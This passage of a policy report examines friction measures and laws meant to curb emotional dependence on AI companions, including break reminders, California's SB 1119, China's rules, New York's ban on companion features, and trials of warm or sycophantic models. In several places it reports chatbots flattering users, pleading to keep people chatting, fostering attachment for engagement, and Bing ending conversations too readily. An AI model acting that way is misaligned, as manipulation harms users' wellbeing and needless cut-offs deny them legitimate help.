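Nobody seems to have tested a delay or a question before each message on people who use AI companions, but companies and legislatures have already introduced friction for whole sessions. It ranges from a pop-up that people can close with one tap to a ban on open-ended chat for everyone under 18. Most of these measures went live or became law before anyone had tested whether they lower dependence.

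### Reminders to take a break

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, users see a pop-up suggesting a break, with a button to keep chatting. OpenAI did not announce how long a session must be to trigger the pop-up. It is as easy to dismiss as TikTok's screen-time reminders, so it will probably be most effective for people who were nearly ready to stop.

A session reminder could still help someone who has lost track of the time, but it would be more informative if it showed that she had been writing for two hours and ten minutes rather than "a while."

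California made break reminders a legal duty in 2025 with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a later bill, summarises SB 243's requirements. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, reminding the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A company that doesn't know the user's age has no such duty.

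New York's earlier companion law also covers adults. Its main requirement, according to Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, is a notice, shown at least once every three hours, telling users that the companion is not a person and "is unable to feel human emotion".

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Some states require the disclosure only at the start, while others require companies to repeat it during long conversations. All but New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors, which generally include tools that let parents manage screen time.

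Nine of the twelve laws don't take effect until 2027. The staggered start could let researchers compare teenagers in states with and without repeated notices, unless companies find it simpler to show everyone the strictest version.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, set a shorter interval and also cover adults. The Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa has translated them in full (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Under Article 18, after every two hours of continuous use, a company must remind users to watch the time. If it detects signs of overdependence or addiction, it must also show a prominent notice that an AI is producing the content.

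Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder as required only for users who show signs of dependence. The full translation does not include this condition, and Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* also describes the reminder as required for all users.

The notice for dependent users is unusual because it responds to dependence itself rather than to time spent. But the rules do not define overdependence, so each company has to decide what signs to look for. If companies choose hours of use, which they already record, the notice will become a second time reminder.

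Article 19 instead removes friction. Companies must give users an easy way to leave, such as typing a keyword, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. That would seem to forbid the replies to farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in American companion apps.

### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

The notices in New York and California are based on the assumption that people will depend less on a chatbot if they remember that it is not human. Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University and Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee doubt this and wrote a commentary on it for the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Campos-Castillo explained their reasoning to Higley in February 2026. In several studies, people formed strong attachments to chatbots even though they knew the chatbots were not human.

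They also think reminders could make dependence worse. Many people confide in a chatbot because they believe it won't judge them, tease them or turn classmates against them. Reminding them that it isn't human draws attention to that advantage, which may lead them to disclose more and become more attached.

Reminders could also cause distress. Some users take comfort from a companion but are sad that it is artificial, and regular notices would keep reminding them of this. Campos-Castillo fears that people who feel they have nobody else might become more likely to think of suicide, as a way to "join" the chatbot in its own reality.

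That last worry is the most serious and has the least evidence. Campos-Castillo points to press coverage of two teenagers who talked regularly to chatbots and later died. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that nobody knows whether this interest led to the chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both.

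Reminders that a companion is not human could plausibly still help. A user who knows this may lose sight of it at midnight, halfway through an absorbing role play, and a notice could bring it back to mind. Early reminders might also keep some people from becoming attached. Studies of attached users can't rule this out, because they leave out anyone whom a reminder might have put off.

Companies also have a duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, whether or not knowing this changes people's behavior. But that duty better supports one clear disclosure at the start than a notice every three hours.

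In February, Campos-Castillo knew of no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments, and no trial of them seems to have appeared since. The nearest evidence is probably from *AI Watchdog*, in which a cartoon dog's dismissible warnings changed what people did. But those warnings appeared in response to particular messages, whereas a legally required reminder appears after three hours.

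SB 243 would be hard to evaluate even with good data, because its notice combines a suggestion to take a break with a statement that the chatbot is not human. Teenagers who saw it might chat less because of the suggestion but become more upset because of the statement. To separate these effects, a trial would have to show some people the first message, some the second, some both and some neither, and measure distress and disclosure as well as time spent chatting. A company could run it with adults in states that require neither message.

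### Limits that minors cannot dismiss

Character.AI has taken the strictest voluntary measure of any large companion company. In October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit in stages. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos.

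People can't click past a ban as they can a reminder, but a ban creates a larger problem, because a teenager can claim to be older or switch to a competing app. Character.AI doesn't seem to have published how many did either, or how the teenagers who left were doing months later.

California put limits on minors' use into law with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Its short name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose family says that a chatbot played a role in his suicide. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. From 1 July 2027, any company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must start them with these settings:

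- a maximum of one hour in a single continuous session
- a maximum of two hours a day, counted across all the companion chatbots the company controls
- no push notifications
- no memory carried over from earlier conversations, with some exceptions from age 16

Only a parent can change the settings. If a teenager's account has no link to a parent's account, they stay as they are.

The June draft had the same one-hour and two-hour figures, but it applied the one-hour figure to a "single conversation". A teenager might have got round that by starting a new chat with another character. The final version refers to a session instead, but it doesn't define how long a pause must be before a new session begins, so a few minutes away from the phone might be enough to restart the hour.

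The daily limit also applies to each company separately. A teenager who has used up two hours on one app can open another company's app and get two more. The substitution that Allcott and colleagues found among adults could easily happen here too, particularly among role-play users who would be happy with a similar character elsewhere.

Companies can avoid working out who is a minor by giving everyone the protections meant for children. They may then lift the time limits only for users they actually know to be adults, so an adult who role-plays for three hours might have to prove his age.

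The limits might also affect people who aren't seeking companionship. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If a general assistant fits that definition, two hours of chemistry homework with it would use up a 17-year-old's daily allowance.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour notice. Instead, companies will have to provide "usage reminders" and repeat the notice about AI periodically, with no fixed interval. These new duties begin in July 2027, but the deletion has no delayed date, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed. Unless another provision covers the first half of 2027, companies may have no duty during that time to remind minors in California to take a break.

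### Ten sessions of twelve minutes

Suppose a 15-year-old opens a companion app ten times a day, for twelve minutes each time. She checks it before school, between lessons, on the bus and in bed. That adds up to two hours:

10 sessions × 12 minutes = 120 minutes

She would never see SB 243's three-hour notice or China's two-hour reminder, because her sessions are too short. SB 1119's one-hour session limit would not affect her, but she would reach its daily limit just as she finished her tenth chat. The table compares her with three other imaginary minors.

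| Pattern in one day | Total | SB 243 | China's time reminder | SB 1119's default limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 12-minute sessions | 2 hours | No notice | No reminder | Nothing cut; an eleventh session blocked |
| One 90-minute session | 1.5 hours | No notice | No reminder | Cut off after one hour; the rest allowed after a break |
| One session of three and a half hours | 3.5 hours | At least one notice | One reminder | Cut off after one hour; no more than two hours that day |
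| Four one-hour sessions, two on each of two companies' apps | 4 hours | No notice | No reminder | Nothing cut |

A rule based on continuous use applies to long sessions but not to constant checking, which is the part of chatbot use that looks most like a scrolling habit. Session length is a poor sign of dependence, so the girl in the example might well be more dependent than someone who role-plays for three hours on a Saturday.

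An opening delay would suit her much better because she would encounter it ten times a day, but none of the laws described here requires one. The ban on push notifications could also help if notifications prompt many of her visits, and it may help her more than either time limit.

### A different approach to feeds

Newsom signed AB 1709, a social media law, on the same day as SB 1119. CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported the two together as part of a set of bills to protect children online, but the two laws take quite different approaches.

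The office of Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who wrote AB 1709, gives notifications, addictive feeds, endless scrolls and autoplay as examples of the addictive features the bill covers. Young people could still use a platform without these features, so a company could keep its teenage users by changing its product. This is the office's explanation, and courts will go by the wording of the law.

SB 1119 mostly leaves the chatbot's basic design alone and limits how long people can use it. This difference from AB 1709 makes sense because a company can remove infinite scroll and still have a feed, with pages or an end, while a chatbot keeps the conversation going by answering, which it can't stop doing and still be a chatbot. The settings that turn off notifications and memory come closest to AB 1709's approach, since they change what draws people back rather than how long they may stay.

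AB 1709 takes effect in January 2027, but it may not survive in its present form. Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*, reports that Meta, TikTok and Google are trying to stop it in federal court. The companies filed separate lawsuits arguing that the law violates their First Amendment right to free speech, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026). Chatbot companies could try a similar argument against SB 1119, although a time limit that parents can lift may be easier to defend than a ban on a design.

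### Are legislators copying rules that already failed?

In a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many chatbot bills apply ineffective social media measures, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, to a very different product. The report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also advises legislators not to regulate time limits.

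Ambrose's report recommends parental controls that include time limits, and approves of a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, for letting parents set them. SB 1119 also gives parents the final decision, so the practical disagreement is about families in which the parent does nothing. In those families, teenagers would have no limit under Ambrose's approach and a limit of two hours a day under SB 1119. Few people use the screen-time tools already on their phones, so most families would probably keep the default.

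Time limits can reduce use, as they did for the adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, who chose their own limits. A teenager who wants to keep talking may respond with more reactance to a limit set by a legislature.

Ambrose is right that the products differ. Experience with social media gives little reason to expect a time limit to help a teenager who confides in an AI companion because she has no one else.

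The sponsors of SB 1119 draw a different lesson from social media. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office about the bill's passage, gives their reasoning, though it isn't a direct reply to Ambrose. Padilla wanted to "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster", and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said technology companies had put profit ahead of children's safety for too long. The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4.

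This is a good argument for acting before all the evidence is in, especially when the possible harms include suicide, but it provides little evidence about whether a two-hour limit will reduce dependence. SB 1119 also requires risk assessments, crisis protocols and restrictions on what chatbots tell children. If children do better after July 2027, it will be hard to know which of these measures helped.

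According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the June draft too prescriptive and burdensome, and a group representing startups thought it would cost small companies disproportionately. Several children's organisations wanted it stricter.

### Distress when a companion changes or disappears

A time limit takes a companion away for the rest of the day. Some companies have permanently changed or removed companions, and users' reactions suggest how badly an abrupt restriction can go.

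In February 2023, Replika's developer removed erotic role play from the app, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. People could still talk to their companions for as long as they liked, but many complained that the companions had turned cold, and some described feelings close to bereavement. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. In March, the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

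None of those people had lost any time with the app. They were distressed because the character had changed. Their reaction shows that a company could badly upset its most attached users without limiting their time, but not what a time limit would do.

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, a general assistant. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm, from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many people protested. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

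These people could still use ChatGPT, but with a different model. Some of them wrote about GPT-4o as a friend or partner, which supports the view that emotional dependence also occurs outside companion apps. Others just preferred its style or had built their work around it, so the volume of protest doesn't measure how many people were attached. Even 0.1 percent of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people.

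China has had the largest and most complete loss of AI companions. On the day the country's rules took effect, its two biggest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed the services that let people create their own AI personas. The companies gave about ten days' notice. Just Security puts Doubao's monthly users at roughly 345 million and Qwen's at 166 million in March 2026, though only some of them had personas. Some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover, and some parents were relieved.

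Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) still reported an "emotional void" among users in September. This is a little more informative than reactions from the first few days because it suggests the loss stayed with some people for weeks.

The rules did not require this shutdown. They forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors but allow them for adults if the company provides the required safeguards. The rules are vague about what counts as ongoing emotional interaction, and the large companies seem to have decided that removing personas was the safest way to comply. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores can remove it.

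Compliance may not have been the only motive. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao called the closure a "product adjustment". They also quote an analyst who thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. Doubao let users export their conversations and planned to delete all the data on 15 October. Its owner, ByteDance, directed users to Maoxiang, its companion app, where some may have rebuilt the same relationship.

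Grief after such a loss is not by itself a sign of unhealthy dependence. People also grieve for dogs, and most recover. The test would be whether users were still struggling to sleep, work or see friends months later, and news reports and forum posts can't establish that. These accounts also come mainly from people upset enough to speak up. The three cases are good evidence that a sudden change can hurt some users badly, but they don't show how many users were hurt or whether those users ended up less dependent.

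A daily limit should be easier to bear than the Replika change because the companion is still there the next morning. But SB 1119's memory setting could resemble that change more closely. If a 14-year-old's companion has remembered her for two years and the company turns its memory off on 1 July 2027, she may feel that it has become a stranger. Companies should warn such users early, phase the change in, and check how they are coping afterwards.

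### Where evidence of an effect could come from

No company seems to have published data on whether its break reminders or time limits reduced dependence. OpenAI could find out fairly easily by withholding the ChatGPT reminder from a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. It would learn how many people stop chatting and how soon they return. If it added a short questionnaire, it would also learn whether they feel less need for the chatbot.

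Some of the new laws require companies to collect information, but rarely on whether safety features work or whether users become emotionally dependent. SB 1119 requires companies to test by 2028 whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but being able to use them doesn't mean they help the child. China's safety assessments cover users' ages and how long they use a service but, as Just Security points out, have no separate category for emotional dependence.

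SB 1119's independent audits look more promising. Auditors must describe what a company has done to reduce risks to children and how it tested whether those measures work. But the first audits of existing products are not due until 2029, and the public will see only a summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including many makers of smaller companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Even a full audit could not show whether any teenager had become less dependent if the larger companies tested their time limits only by measuring minutes of use.

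## Changing what the chatbot says

Developers can train a chatbot to disagree with a user, suggest stopping for the night, accept a goodbye or ask whether the user has talked to anyone else. Designers can slow or block a feed, but they can't make it suggest that someone call her sister.

Only some of these changes are friction. A companion that breaks off a role play to suggest a rest adds friction because it interrupts the user, even though the interruption comes from the chatbot and not the interface. If a user says "good night" and the companion says it back instead of pressing her to stay, the developer has removed a manipulative feature without adding friction. Making a chatbot less flattering doesn't obstruct users either, but it gives them less reason to come back.

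Friction looked least promising for people attached to a particular companion, because a pause doesn't change why they want to talk to it. Changing what the companion says might, since its replies are a large part of what they are attached to. For the same reason, the change can hurt them, as Replika's users found in 2023.

### Turning a model's warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave people versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that shifts those representations towards relationship-seeking replies, and added it in different amounts:

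h′ = h + λv

- h is the model's internal representation of the conversation at one layer.
- v is the steering vector.
- λ (lambda) is the dose.
- h′ is the shifted representation, from which the model produces its reply.

At a dose of 1, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

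The researchers randomly assigned 1,996 British adults to one of five doses, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A random half discussed personal matters, and the rest debated government policy. The model remembered earlier conversations for half of the participants. The table compares people who had positive doses with people who had negative ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

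| Outcome | Difference with a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Reliance on the AI for problems and advice | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| How engaging the conversations were | +7.4 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No detectable change |
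| Social health after four weeks | No detectable change |

The question about sadness comes closest to measuring emotional dependence, though being sad that a week's chats are over is milder than being distressed when a companion is unavailable. The six-point difference is modest, but it came from short conversations with a model that participants hadn't chosen.

Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the model's warmth seems to have put people off. A company that toned down only its most effusive companion might therefore make people more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models, and the typical 2025 release corresponded to a dose of about 0.28.

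People's enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions over the month. In the first session, relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week rose, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. Combining such a model with personal topics raised this to about one more in every 11.

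This is a pattern in ratings, not a diagnosis. The researchers paid people to chat on a fixed schedule, so the trial can't show whether a warmer model makes people keep chatting longer than they intended.

In another comparison, talking about personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as how the model talked. Memory had little effect on attachment. This weakens the case for laws that restrict memory, though four weeks of short chats give a model much less to remember than two years of personal conversations.

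Coldness had a drawback too. At the end, people could give up extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. Among those with the coldest model, 15.8 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other doses.

### Chatbots that agree too much

Flattery may also affect how people feel about each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Some had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that supported their views. Others had these conversations with a neutral version or one that challenged them, and a control group had no AI.

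By the end, people with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, though they spent no less time with other people. The agreeable version seems to have changed how they compared other people with the chatbot. People with the neutral version felt clearly better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but that gap almost disappeared with the agreeable version.

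The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so agreement probably mattered more than it would in an ordinary chat. Still, the result gives some reason to train a chatbot to disagree, or at least not to agree by default.

Both trials gave people a new chatbot whose manner stayed the same throughout, so they don't show what happens when a company changes a companion that someone has had for a year.

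### Training ChatGPT to discourage reliance

OpenAI has published the most detailed attempt to train a general assistant to discourage emotional reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. With help from clinicians, the company wrote a guide to good and bad replies, trained the model on it, and measured how often the model's replies followed it.

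OpenAI estimated that replies that fell short of the guide became about 80 percent less common in real use. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, compliance rose from 50 to 97 percent. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 42 percent fewer undesirable replies.

The jump from 50 to 97 percent overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the test from cases its existing models handled badly, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed. Other language models did the grading. Clinicians who judged replies on emotional reliance and other sensitive subjects agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a reply that complies with OpenAI's guide may not satisfy every expert.

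OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, although it warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

Its sample reply shows how difficult this is to get right. A user says she likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people give her, not to replace them, which is mild friction because it redirects her. But it also says she can talk to it "anytime" and ends by asking why conversations with it feel easier. That question invites another message, probably a personal one, so a reply can follow the guide and still prolong the conversation.

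OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a later test in which simulated users pushed the model over long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the policy on emotional reliance in 96.1 percent of its replies, compared with 98.9 percent for the previous ChatGPT model, a difference OpenAI did not consider significant. At the new model's rate, about two replies in a 50-reply conversation would break the policy, though most real users don't push so hard. On a separate test of replies to under-18s, the new model scored 92.1 percent. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse romantic role play with teenagers.

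All these figures measure ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything on whether people who received the improved replies became less attached to ChatGPT or saw more of their friends.

Anthropic has studied how people use Claude for companionship and emotional support, and says it does not want AI to exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue. Its closest equivalent to OpenAI's long-conversation test covers mental health, suicide and self-harm, not attachment. Anthropic takes real conversations that older models sometimes handled badly and has a newer model continue them from the middle, where it is harder for the model to change course. The same method would suit testing for emotional reliance, because a chatbot that has played someone's girlfriend for months has a lot of earlier dialogue to stay consistent with. No large AI companion company seems to have published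 comparable figures for its characters.

### Chatbots that end the conversation

Auren, a paid personal-growth app built on Claude, goes further than suggesting a break. Its model can block users for a period it sets, according to *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025). It can also block them permanently, though this tends to happen only after abuse or serious breaches of the terms.

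Blocking the user is the strictest kind of friction, but unlike a timer, the model can take account of what the user has been saying. It could end a circular midnight argument after twenty minutes and let a useful conversation run for two hours. It could also misjudge the conversation, and a block from a character the user is fond of may feel like a rejection. Nobody seems to have published data on how users respond to Auren's blocks, or on whether the blocks make them less dependent on it.

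Some Claude models can also end a conversation, though Anthropic introduced the feature mainly in case the models have interests that abusive chats could harm. Ensign and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4's instructions describe it as a last resort and forbid it during a mental health crisis. But a user can ask Claude to end a chat, and according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, nobody can then add messages to that thread. Someone who wanted to stop a long role play could ask Claude to end it, but this is a weak limit because it closes only that thread.

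Microsoft's Bing chatbot ended conversations when they became confrontational, and users complained that it did so too often. Companies that want to try this with AI companions should probably let users opt in beforehand.

Young people have suggested gentler changes. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop in which 13 Americans aged 18 to 24 designed chatbot features for more mindful use. Participants wanted the chatbot to make clear from the start which kinds of mental health support it could and couldn't give. That might lead someone to see a counsellor before confiding much in the chatbot. They also wanted it to begin by asking about things like ethnicity and family, so that its advice would fit their lives. These questions could improve the advice, but they also prompt users to share personal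 information, and participants rarely discussed what that meant for their privacy.

### New York's ban on companion-like behaviour

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, a law that will regulate what chatbots say to children from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not provide to under-18s. The table pairs the features closest to companionship with the most relevant evidence, all of which comes from adults.

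| Barred with minors | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or able to feel; claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user | A relationship-seeking manner raised attachment (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Flattery and sycophancy | Agreeable AI slightly lowered satisfaction with human contact (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| Unprompted questions about the user's emotions | Personal topics raised reliance, but the trial did not vary who brought them up (Kirk and colleagues) |
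| Using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before | Memory had little effect on attachment over four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Pleading replies to a goodbye kept people chatting slightly longer (De Freitas and colleagues) |

The law also bars deceiving minors about the chatbot's nature, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and promoting suicide, self-harm or drug abuse. It prohibits sexual material and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails. The attorney general can ban other features that simulate companionship.

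A company must apply the same restrictions to anyone whose age it hasn't checked. Unless the attorney general sets a different rule, it can take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. The definition of a companion covers almost any generative AI that people can talk to in ordinary language, including general assistants.

California's SB 1119 will let a 15-year-old talk to a devoted, flattering companion for two hours a day. New York's law doesn't limit time, but it will bar the chatbot from claiming to love her or bringing up what she said last week. The imaginary girl who opens her app ten times a day for twelve minutes each time would stay within California's limit, but she would notice New York's rules from her first message.

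Most of these rules remove a feature instead of adding an obstacle, but they could end some kinds of use. A chatbot can't suggest to a minor that it is a fictional character who is alive or has human emotions, which seems to rule out most role play for minors. The ban on emotional appeals should stop a companion from begging someone to stay, but it doesn't clearly cover hinting that it has one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people talking longest. Even OpenAI's sample reply might break the law if sent to a minor, because the model says it is "really glad" that the user enjoys talking to it.

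### Objections and replies

Adults may reasonably resent a chatbot that tells them to call a friend. OpenAI's training gives them little say, since it applies to ChatGPT's default model. New York leaves adults more freedom, because anyone who passes an age check can have as flattering a companion as they like.

The argument about paternalism toward teenagers is mostly about which ages and products the law should cover. CCIA's *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), from a technology trade association, asked legislators to restrict the bill to children under 13 so that it would not limit teenagers' access to information. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would cover homework tutors and language-learning apps. The final law exempts research and technical tools, but only if they can't discuss anything else.

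Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, said legislators had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Preventing such deaths is a strong reason to bar replies that encourage suicide or secrecy, but a much weaker reason to stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old which of two novels it prefers.

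Lonely people could lose a source of comfort. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner improved people's mood just after a conversation but not their emotional or social health after a month, which partly answers this concern. But the trial sampled the general population, and an average effect of zero could hide real benefits for a few people. The widow from the start of the report may value a pleasant quarter of an hour each evening even if no questionnaire detects a benefit. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that choice matters, which is a reason to let adults decide for themselves. A chatbot can also respond attentively to the widow without claiming to have missed her.

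Users might move to a more flattering product. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions of their chatbot, 54.6 percent preferred to continue with the agreeable one, so a company that changes its chatbot alone may lose customers. A law reduces that problem by binding competitors too, though teenagers may still find apps that ignore it. First impressions exaggerate the loss, since people in the British trial warmed to the relationship-avoiding models over the month. But those participants had agreed to keep talking to the models, and an ordinary user could leave after a day.

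Jeon and colleagues warn that discouraging chatbot use could lead some teenagers to continue in secret, without meeting the need behind it. Changing the replies carries less of this risk than a ban does, because the teenager can still talk to the chatbot and it can still suggest someone who might help.

Compliance will be difficult to check because people will disagree about whether a reply is flattery or ordinary encouragement, whereas anyone can measure two hours. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, points out in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. The attorney general can clarify them through rules, and has some reason to, since her office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Companies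 that remain unsure may also remove harmless friendliness to avoid penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Outsiders don't need a company's help to test what its chatbot says. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media found that some safeguards in OpenAI's teen product did not work as promised. Common Sense Media campaigned for New York's law, so it isn't a neutral judge, but researchers with no stake in the law could run similar tests.

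Such tests will tend to miss what happens in long relationships, because an inspector with a new account sees only a companion's first few days, while a teenager may have been confiding in one for a year. Regulators could require companies to test each new model on long conversations that users have agreed to share, much as Anthropic does, and to publish how many replies break the rules.

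## Whether using a chatbot less reduces dependence

Time limits, break reminders and opening delays are meant to make people use a chatbot less. They can reduce dependence this way only if using a chatbot less makes people less dependent on it. Several studies have found that heavy users are worse off, but very few have looked at what happens when those users cut down.

### Heavy users who fare worse

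In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. None of these assignments had a significant effect on the outcomes.

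People could also talk for longer than five minutes, and those who chose to were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that these associations were small and that the experiment had no group without a chatbot.

The researchers randomised how people talked to the chatbot and what about, but let them choose how much time to spend. The link between time and outcomes is therefore only a correlation, and it doesn't show that heavy users would have done better if they had used it less.

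Heavy chatbot use could correlate with loneliness even if chatting had no effect on loneliness. Suppose half the people in a study are lonely and chat for 30 minutes a day because they have nobody else to talk to, while the others chat for ten. The heavy users would be lonelier, but limiting them to ten minutes a day would leave them just as lonely.

This is *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. It is a particular problem with dependence, because people who struggle to stop using a chatbot will use it more. Something else could also cause both. A man who loses his job has more free hours and fewer colleagues to talk to, so his chatbot use and his loneliness might both rise. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start of the study wouldn't account for this if he lost the job in week two.

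### Which comes first, loneliness or use

Repeated surveys can at least show which change tends to come first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. In each survey, between 26 and 30 percent said they used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

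People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and increased use also tended to precede greater isolation. This would fit a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to a chatbot and then become lonelier.

The evidence that chatbot use leads to emotional isolation is weaker than the evidence for the reverse. It comes from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is a more stable trait and harder to shift in either direction. That may be right, but an effect that appears on only one of two measures needs replication, and Folk and Dunn urge caution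 because their analyses were exploratory.

They also asked about major life events, such as moving home or a breakup. Breakups tended to precede lower social connection but not more chatbot use, so they don't seem to explain why lower connection and more chatbot use go together, though other influences could.

If loneliness does drive use, friction acts on a symptom, though it might still do some good if use also worsens loneliness.

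### Giving people a companion

Researchers can also test cause and effect by giving a chatbot to people who don't have one. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a broad measure of how people felt about their relationships and activities.

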